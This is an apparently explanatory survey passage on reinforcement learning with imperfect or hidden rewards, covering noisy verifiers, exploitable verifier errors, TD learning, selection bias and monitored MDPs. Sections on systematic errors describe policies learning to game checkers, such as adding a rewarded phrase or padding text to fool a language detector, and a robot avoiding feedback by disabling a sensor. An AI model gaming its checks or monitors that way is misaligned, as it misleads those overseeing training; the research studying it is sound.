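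Training can improve a model even at J = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, strengthens habits the model already has. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a gain on an old benchmark doesn't prove that the reward was informative.

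### Why the end point can still fall

The "rate, not fate" result assumes that only the reward influences the policy. A KL penalty breaks this assumption, because the best policy then depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which random errors reduce from 1 to J. If the reference pass rate is 0.1 and β = 0.25, the earlier formula gives a best pass rate of 0.86 with a perfect verifier but only 0.55 with J = 0.6. More training won't raise this optimum, but lowering β to 0.15 would restore it to 0.86. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that noise also lowers the final pass rate in GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation complicates the algebra, and Rad and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their own model.

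A limited budget can have the same effect in practice. Rad and colleagues' noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and the researchers say that 1,410 steps were too few to show where the runs would have ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* directly tested whether extra computation makes up for noise by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with artificial errors and increasing the number of answers per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation.

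Noise also harms some models more than others. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several on the MATH benchmark with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.4. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points of accuracy compared with error-free training, but Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The training used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, without clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from another study. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, against 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

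It also matters which errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In one set of runs, they flipped all the test results for a whole group of answers at once. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one. On 90 other problems, the model trained without errors passed 89.0% of the tests. Models trained with flip rates of up to 20% scored within 1 point of that, while the score was 2 points lower at 30% and much lower at 40%. Because the samples are small, the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

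Flipping 10% of the answers individually did more harm, with a best score of 86.4% against 90.0% without errors. The expected reward is the same as when 10% of groups are flipped, but the normalisation has a different effect. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. If the verifier wrongly rejects all of them, they all get the same reward, so the group has no gradient. If it rejects just one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, although none of them should become more or less likely. Such updates cancel out on average but add noise. Plesner and colleagues ran most of the individual-flip settings only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

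### Which errors real checkers make

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. Checkers reject correct answers because these can take many forms, only some of which the checker recognises, while a wrong answer rarely matches the reference by accident. Settings also make a large difference. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equal forms.

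Unit tests mostly err by accepting bad programs. A test suite runs a program on only a few inputs, so a faulty program passes if none of them exposes the fault. A correct program always passes if the tests themselves are correct. When researchers expanded the tests of the HumanEval programming benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, repeated attempts at 28.5% of sampled tasks produced a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

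These tendencies depend on what the checker compares, so they can reverse. In one study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference solution. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but it can't detect errors in translating the original problem into a formal statement. A language model that compares answers with a reference may recognise correct answers in unusual forms, but it also accepts more wrong answers. On MATH-500, one such verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, giving J = 0.50. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, giving J = 0.90.

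The reference can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions have errors. A flawed reference solution or a narrow formatting rule produces the same mistake every time, so a single J doesn't fully describe its effect on training.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on some property of the answer. The difference matters because a policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error.

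Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 1% of its answers contain a certain phrase, and the verifier is correct except that it accepts any answer with that phrase. At first ρ⁺ is 0.01 and J is 0.99, so the verifier looks nearly perfect. But an answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common until nearly every answer contains it. By then ρ⁺ is close to 1 and J is close to 0.

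Egashira and colleagues planted errors like this in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With the correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic false negatives usually had the same effect. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the models learned to use another format and then improved normally. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. A verifier that rejects every answer on a whole topic is worse, because the model cannot earn a reward there.

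Systematic false positives made accuracy plateau or collapse. In one case, the verifier accepted answers that were close to the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, which left no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. In other cases, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. One word appeared alongside otherwise normal reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another appeared with a style of working that produced wrong sums, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

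To explain the difference, the researchers measured each feature's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the feature would have under a correct verifier. If a feature is common and its conditional advantage is negative, training reinforces a feature that makes answers worse, and the model collapses. If the conditional advantage is positive, accuracy tends to level off instead. A rare feature with a negative conditional advantage usually disappears before it does harm.

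The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of final accuracy. A verifier that accepted close answers on only one side of the true value made strictly fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final accuracy. The one-sided rule rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

With a correct verifier used once every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct answers.

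Verifiers with natural flaws can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model verifier for mathematics that caused 5 of 10 training runs to collapse after the policy found answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. Whether this happens also depends on the policy, which must find a flaw before it can exploit it.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Incomplete unit tests also produce systematic false positives, because the same faulty program passes every time. To measure how much this matters, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two groups of models on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang chose the main comparison and the criterion for success before running the experiment.

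The second group scored 0.20 points better on the additional tests for tasks outside the training set. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the threshold for meaningful harm. Two other model families also stayed below that threshold. The original tests still inflated rewards during training by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that about 48% were truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the additional tests.

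The models didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. This is probably because each task's tests miss different faults, so no single kind of mistake earns a false reward on every task. Also, when right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. But in 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favoured only wrong code. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or models trained for longer might still learn to exploit the tests.

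Systematic errors can reduce accuracy even if the policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the model's own wrong answers replaced correct reference answers. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. Random flips would still reward the right answer most of the time, but when a reference was replaced, the only rewarded answer was a mistake the model already tended to make.

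### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a correction can remove the average effect of random errors. The method comes from supervised learning. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended an earlier two-class result to any number of classes. They start from a matrix T, whose entries give the probability that a label of one class is recorded as another.

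Their backward correction multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T. For two classes with the earlier rates of 0.1 and 0.3, this is the same as changing the target from 1 to 1.5 when the recorded label is "yes", and from 0 to −0.17 when it is "no". A case that is truly "yes" then has an average target of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and one that is truly "no" has 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. The unusual targets for complementary labels, such as −1 for the excluded class, come from the same formula.

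The forward correction leaves the labels unchanged and applies the label error rates to the prediction. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the recorded label should be "yes" with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52, and the loss compares 0.52 with the recorded labels. Without the correction, the model would learn to predict 0.52. Both corrections lead to the right probabilities with enough data, but the forward one worked better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, partly because it doesn't require inverting T. They also showed how to estimate T from noisy labels alone if each class has some examples that certainly belong to it. Errors in this estimate were the main obstacle to better results.

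For reinforcement learning, the backward correction replaces the observed reward r̃ with (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J, whose average is the true reward. Subtracting the group mean removes ρ⁺, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This restores the balance with a KL penalty and otherwise acts like a higher learning rate, but it also magnifies the noise. Standard GRPO cancels even this effect because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all.

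The method was tested with reward models whose scores were converted to yes or no. The error rates were estimated on a held-out fifth of the training questions with known answers, after half of those answers were deliberately made wrong. With one reward model, which accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2% under Dr. GRPO. The gains on programming tasks were at most 1.5 points. Answers made wrong on purpose may be easier or harder to recognise than a policy's own mistakes, so the estimated rates may not hold during training.

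Some of the gains may also be due to chance. For standard GRPO, the researchers compared no correction with a version that corrected the reward but kept the usual division. According to their algebra, the two give identical advantages, but the runs differed by 3.7 points with one reward model. The full correction's gains over no correction were smaller, at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

Cai and colleagues developed both corrections for GRPO. Their forward version needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected answers a weight of ρ⁻ − 1. If the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate is 0.3, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7. A right answer then has an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. The false-positive rate affects the size of this difference but not its direction, so the correction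 doesn't need it. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. They found that the forward version learned faster than the backward one and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi put its gains with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both corrections assume that the errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change their order, so an answer that the verifier always wrongly accepts still earns the highest reward.

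Such errors have to be fixed in the checker or its tests. For false negatives, Gupta and Joshi consult a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. For leaky tests, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed additional ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would produce false rewards during training, and repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those rewards.

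## What can be done when an outcome has not been seen, or never will be?

Even an unreliable verifier scores every answer, but a learner often has to take a training step without any score and use an estimate of the outcome instead. This is safer when the reward is only delayed than when nobody will ever see it, because a delayed reward will correct the estimate once it arrives.

### Using the next prediction as a target

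A forecasting question resolves once, so its training step can wait for the answer. In a game or a long task, waiting wastes information, because each move already changes how well things are likely to end. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this information. The model keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s, which is the total discounted reward the learner can expect from there on. When the learner moves from s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r, the target for V(s) is r + γV(s′), and the update moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

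V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. Only r is an observation. The rest of the target is the model's own current estimate, a practice that researchers call bootstrapping.

In a chain of three states, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to the end of the episode with a reward of 10. There are no other rewards. With γ = 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. All the estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

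| After episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |

In the first episode, only V(C) changes, because only its target contains a real reward. In the second, the target for B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so V(B) rises to 2.25. V(A) first changes in the third episode.

If the learner waited until the episode ended and used the actual discounted total as the target, all three estimates would move in the first episode, to 4.05, 4.5 and 5. Bootstrapping helps when outcomes are random. Suppose 100 earlier episodes started at C and earned 10 on average, and then the first episode from B passes through C and earns nothing. The actual total gives B a target of 0, while TD gives it 0.9 × 10 = 9, which draws on all 100 earlier episodes.

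That target is right only if what happens after C doesn't depend on how the learner got there, an assumption called the Markov property. If C is worth less to learners who arrive from B, the actual totals are better targets. Ahilan describes a compromise that adds up the real rewards of several steps and uses an estimate only for what follows. With two-step targets in the chain, B's target in the first episode would be 0.9 × 10 = 9.

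### Why the estimates settle

Noisy sale prices work as targets because their errors average to zero. Errors in temporal-difference (TD) targets don't, because the value estimate V(s′) starts out wrong and the same error enters the target every time. The estimates still become correct, because discounting shrinks the error.

Let E be the largest error in any state's estimate. The average target for a state is correct except for the error in the next state's value, and the target multiplies that error by γ. So the average target is off by at most γE. If every estimate moves to its average target, the largest error falls to γE or less. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls to 9, then to 8.1, and after 44 rounds it is below 0.1. In general, if T replaces every estimate with its average target, any two sets of estimates U and V satisfy

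max |T(U) − T(V)| ≤ γ max |U − V|.

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. The true values are the only set of values that T leaves unchanged.

A real learner receives one sampled target at a time rather than the average. If it stores a separate estimate for every state in a table, the estimates still converge, provided it keeps visiting every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of the noise shrinks to zero. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit to a state meets both requirements.

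Q-learning applies the same idea to choosing actions. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This target uses the best next action even if the learner takes a different one, so Q-learning can learn the best policy from off-policy data, which are data that another policy produced. When the Q values are stored in a table, Q-learning converges under similar conditions, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

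### When the estimates run away

Most problems have too many states for a table, so engineers use a network whose parameters are shared across all states. Changing one state's estimate then changes the others, and the contraction argument no longer applies.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) illustrates the danger with two states. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model estimates the two values as w and 2w, where w is its only parameter, so it is exactly right when w = 0. Suppose w starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. On a step from state 1, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and the estimate is 1, so w rises to 1.098. This also raises the estimate for state 2, and therefore the next target for state 1. On a step from state 2, the target is only slightly below the estimate, so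 w falls by just 0.4%. If the data contain both steps equally often, w reaches about 7,700 after 100 steps of each kind.

A learner that followed the chain would leave state 1 once and then stay in state 2. With at least 24 steps from state 2 for every step from state 1, the small decreases outweigh the increase, and w shrinks to zero. Keeping a separate estimate for each state in a table would also prevent the problem, because raising the estimate for state 1 would not change the estimate for state 2. Using actual totals as targets would prevent it too, since these are all zero.

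Divergence in the example therefore requires three ingredients: function approximation (shared parameters in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named this combination the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to a six-state example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, and states that any two of the ingredients are safe together. The survey uses this rule to explain why TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, learned successfully. TD-Gammon combined bootstrapping with function approximation, but trained on games played by the policy whose values it was estimating. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an exception to the rule, in which training diverged on a policy's own data because the policy's current preferences determined which data it was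 trained on next.

Reweighting the data by action doesn't fully solve the problem either. In this method, the learner multiplies each update by the action's probability under the policy of interest, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this corrects the targets but not how often each state appears in the data. Models with shared parameters need those frequencies to be correct, though tables don't. The two-state example has only one action, so every ratio is 1 and w still diverges.

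DQN, the Atari system that clipped its rewards, uses all three ingredients, and its designers stabilised its training in two ways. They stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, so that successive updates didn't all concern the same stretch of a game. They also computed the targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed while the original trains. The program either replaces the copy's weights with the main network's at intervals or shifts them gradually towards the main network's.

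A target network slows the feedback but doesn't remove it. In the two-state example, if the copy holds w = 1, both targets are 1.98, and the best-fitting w, with equal weight on the two states, is 1.188. The next refresh therefore raises the targets by 18.8%, as does each one after it, so they grow without limit. Experiments show that the method works well on many tasks, but the convergence proof for tables doesn't explain why.

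### The highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning's target also tends to be too high, because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, independently of the other. The maximum is 4 only when both estimates are low, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 6. Its average is therefore 5.5, even though each estimate is right on average. With ten such actions, the average is 5.998. The maximum is a nonlinear function, so the errors don't cancel, just as they didn't in the tone-mapped pictures.

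Bootstrapping passes the overestimate on to earlier states. If the maximum is 0.5 too high at every step and γ is 0.99, the values end up too high by 0.99 × 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 49.5. The error also affects behaviour if it is larger for some actions than for others, because the agent then prefers actions it knows little about.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors. It uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example, the second set's estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6 whichever action is chosen, so it averages 5. If one action is better than the other, the result tends to be slightly too low, because the method sometimes picks the worse action.

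### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

The bank described earlier has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. Suppose 200 people apply, 100 with steady incomes and 100 with irregular ones. If the bank lent to everyone, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second would repay, which is 75% overall. It actually lends to 80 people with steady incomes, of whom 72 repay, and 20 with irregular incomes, of whom 12 repay. The repayment rate among these 100 borrowers is 84%, and a model trained without accounting for this selection would learn that figure.

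One option is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Let m(x) denote the predicted repayment rate of applicants with features x, here their type of income. The borrowers' records give m = 0.9 for steady incomes and 0.6 for irregular ones. Of the 100 applicants who got no loan, 20 have steady incomes and 80 have irregular ones, so the predicted number of repayments is 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.6 = 66. Adding the 84 observed repayments gives 150 out of 200, or 75%. This method relies on the predictions being right for people who got no loan.

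Another remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which needs no prediction of the outcome. Let e(x) be the probability that the bank observes the outcome of an applicant with features x. Each observed case gets a weight of 1/e(x), so the estimated average over N applicants is

(1/N) Σ Oᵢyᵢ/e(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and Oᵢ is 1 if the bank observed the outcome and 0 otherwise. Here e is 0.8 for steady incomes and 0.2 for irregular ones. The 72 repayments count as 72/0.8 = 90 and the 12 as 12/0.2 = 60, which again makes 150. Each borrower with an irregular income stands for five applicants. In training, the program multiplies each observed case's gradient by the same weight, and the average gradient then equals the one that complete data would give. This requires correct probabilities.

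The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts with a prediction for everyone and adds the weighted errors of the predictions that the bank can check:

(1/N) Σ [m(xᵢ) + Oᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/e(xᵢ)].

If the predictions are right, the errors average to zero and their weights don't matter. If the probabilities are right, the second part cancels whatever error the predictions contain. Suppose an analyst overlooks income, and so either predicts 0.84 for everyone or gives everyone a 0.5 probability of getting a loan. The three methods then give these estimates of the true 75%:

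| Method | Both right | Wrong predictions | Wrong probabilities | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in | 75% | 84% | 75% | 84% |
| Weighting | 75% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Doubly robust | 75% | 75% | 75% | 84% |

The expression in square brackets can also serve as an ordinary training target. For applicants with irregular incomes, the predicted repayment rate of 0.84 is wrong, but the estimated probability of getting a loan, 0.2, is right. The target is 1.64 for an applicant who gets a loan and repays, −3.36 for one who gets a loan and defaults, and 0.84 for one who gets no loan. These values average to 0.6, the true repayment rate, so a model trained on them with squared error learns that rate.

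Such extreme targets are noisy. For applicants with irregular incomes, the variance of the target would be 0.24 if the bank could observe every outcome. It is 2.64 under simple weighting and 1.2 under the doubly robust formula with correct predictions, so good predictions reduce the noise even when the probabilities are exactly right.

All three methods assume that the approval decision depends only on recorded features and chance. If loan officers also judge applicants by an interview that nobody writes down, borrowers will differ from rejected applicants with the same recorded income, and no weights based on x can correct for that. The forecasting questions that had resolved by June violate this assumption completely, because a question could resolve early only if its answer was "yes". Weighting also requires e(x) to be above zero everywhere. If the bank never lends to students, it has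 no student borrowers to give extra weight to, and any prediction for students is extrapolated from other people.

A bank can meet both conditions by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. The bank then knows each applicant's probability of approval exactly, and the doubly robust estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. The drawbacks are some bad loans and, if the bank approves one in fifty of these applicants, a weight of 50 on each of their loans. Checking the true outcome in a small random sample of cases can correct other proxies in the same way.

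### Surrogates for slow outcomes

Some outcomes are eventually seen in every case, but too late to be useful. To find out whether a treatment prevents deaths, doctors may have to follow patients for years, so they look for a surrogate, an earlier measurement that predicts the outcome. An analyst can use old cases with a known surrogate and outcome to learn h(s, x), the average outcome of cases with surrogate value s and features x. For a new case, the analyst can use h(s, x) as the target as soon as the surrogate is known.

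The method assumes that the relationship in the old cases still holds in the new ones, and that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. TD learning makes the second assumption when it uses the next state as a surrogate for all later rewards, and there the Markov property justifies it. In medicine and business, no comparable property guarantees that a single measurement captures every effect of a treatment.

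A famous failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose full results for these drugs were published in 1991, enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Over ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The count of extra beats predicted death in untreated patients and improved with treatment, but it didn't capture the fatal disturbances of the heart rhythm that the drugs could also cause.

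A trained policy adds to this risk, because it searches for whatever actions improve the surrogate, including actions that do nothing for the outcome.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Unlike the learner in the bank's case, an agent that acts in the world often influences which outcomes it sees. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative reward, but the spill is just as undesirable. The robot shouldn't conclude that the owner doesn't mind spills, or that disabling a sensor is a good way to avoid negative feedback.

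A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, the presence of the agent's owner could be a monitor state, and asking the owner for feedback could be a monitor action with a negative reward. At each step the environment generates a reward, but the agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means no reward was shown. The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of all environment and monitor rewards, including those it doesn't see.

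Suppose the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the actual reward or nothing, and the agent has some chance of seeing each reward under at least one condition. The agent can then learn a reward model from the rewards it sees and use the model's predictions for the rest. With tabular methods and unlimited exploration, this leads to the best policy. The approach is the same as the bank's method of filling in missing outcomes, except that the agent can choose actions that reveal more of them.

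### Why optimism fails, and how to look for rewards

Optimistic exploration relies on each trial to correct a guess that was too high, so it fails if trying an action reveals nothing. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are excellent, and collecting one without pushing the button doesn't change this assumption. The agent therefore avoids the button and keeps collecting the small coin forever because it is nearer.

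The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only by first pushing the button, which never looks like the best move. The researchers therefore separated exploration from the estimated rewards. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and takes the least-tried combination as its goal. If log t divided by the goal's count is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 10,000 unless it has tried every combination at least 10 times. By step one million, the required number of tries has risen only to 14, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

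The agent learns a separate set of values to find its way to a goal. It learns them by TD updates, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which it can always observe regardless of what the monitor hides.

The experiments used small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid each non-zero reward half of the time, and another revealed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs per setting, the new method was the only one of six that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Optimism was the best method when the agent saw every reward and moves had predictable effects, but it failed even with the monitor that hid rewards at random. All six methods filled in hidden rewards with a learned model. The other five methods also explored according to values based on that model, so they never gathered the data to correct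 it.

### Assuming the worst about what can never be seen

If an agent can never observe some rewards, no amount of exploration will identify the best policy. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, instead seek the minimax-optimal policy. This is the best policy for the worst case that is consistent with every reward the agent could ever observe. In that case, each reward the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value.

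For example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It can never observe the reward for going left. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the chest is there. The designer has to supply the lowest possible reward, much as optimistic methods need the highest. If the designer sets this minimum too high, the agent may take a shortcut through places that do serious harm.

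Pessimism can also stop the agent from ever looking for rewards that it could see with some effort. The researchers' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent assumes the lowest possible value for every reward it has never seen. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and tries to see new rewards, giving priority to actions that may still reveal one. After n failed attempts at an action, its upper estimate of the chance of seeing the reward is 1 − exp(−c/n). With c = 3, this estimate is 0.95 after one attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops trying to see rewards that never appear. The number of observe episodes grows only logarithmically.

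Kazemipour and colleagues proved a limit on how many steps the agent spends following a policy clearly worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. They also showed that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on 1/ρ in a simpler bandit problem.

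In one test, an agent moved through a grid containing a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells that also gave −10 but whose rewards the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to reach the chest and avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 exploration method kept walking through them because it never revised its random initial guesses about their rewards. When the new algorithm was given a correct description of the monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps. It beat the 2024 method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other 5.

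The grid favoured pessimism because its hidden rewards were the lowest possible. The researchers note that the older method would also eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses were pessimistic. The comparison is therefore partly between assumptions about hidden rewards. The new algorithm also explores faster, a separate advantage that appeared in a task where the agent could see every reward as well.

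### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

A neural network can predict a hidden reward from rewards observed in similar situations, unlike a table, which treats each state as unrelated to the others. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid, a task with more than 10²¹ states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one.

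In the first experiment, the robot saw its reward only on steps when it chose to monitor it, which carried a penalty of 0.2. With a learned reward model, it soon stopped monitoring and watered the plants almost optimally. When the program treated unseen rewards as zero, the robot monitored on every step. This makes sense because watering a dry plant then appears to earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. When the program discarded steps with unseen rewards, the robot monitored whenever it watered a plant.

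Next, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. In theory, nobody can identify the best policy here, since watering plants on the right might be harmful. The reward model still predicted rewards about equally well in both halves, and the robot watered plants in both. It succeeded because plants had the same value on both sides, which it could not have learned from its data.

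The researchers then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus. The robot had never seen this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different in its input.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. In each training round, they drew ten of the models and improved the policy against either the model that gave it the lowest reward or the average of the lowest five. In this experiment, the left half contained plants and cacti, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants on the left. That kind's input code shared a feature with ordinary plants but none with cacti. The cautious policies watered that kind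 about a fifth as often, and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often.

Using the lowest of the ten predictions makes the robot cautious only when the models disagree. The models learned from the same rewards and differed only in their random starting points, so they may all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar plant. The lowest prediction would then be as wrong as the rest, and the robot would water the plant anyway.

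## How well does a learned reward model stand in for the true value?

A learned reward model can rank answers well when they resemble the ones it learned from. But training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, and some of those score high only because the reward model overrates them. The plant-watering robot received some real rewards, but none can be observed for a summary or a piece of advice, so engineers usually train the reward model on people's choices between two answers.

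### From choices to scores

The standard formula for such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. It gives each answer i a score rᵢ and sets

probability that a rater prefers i to j = 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

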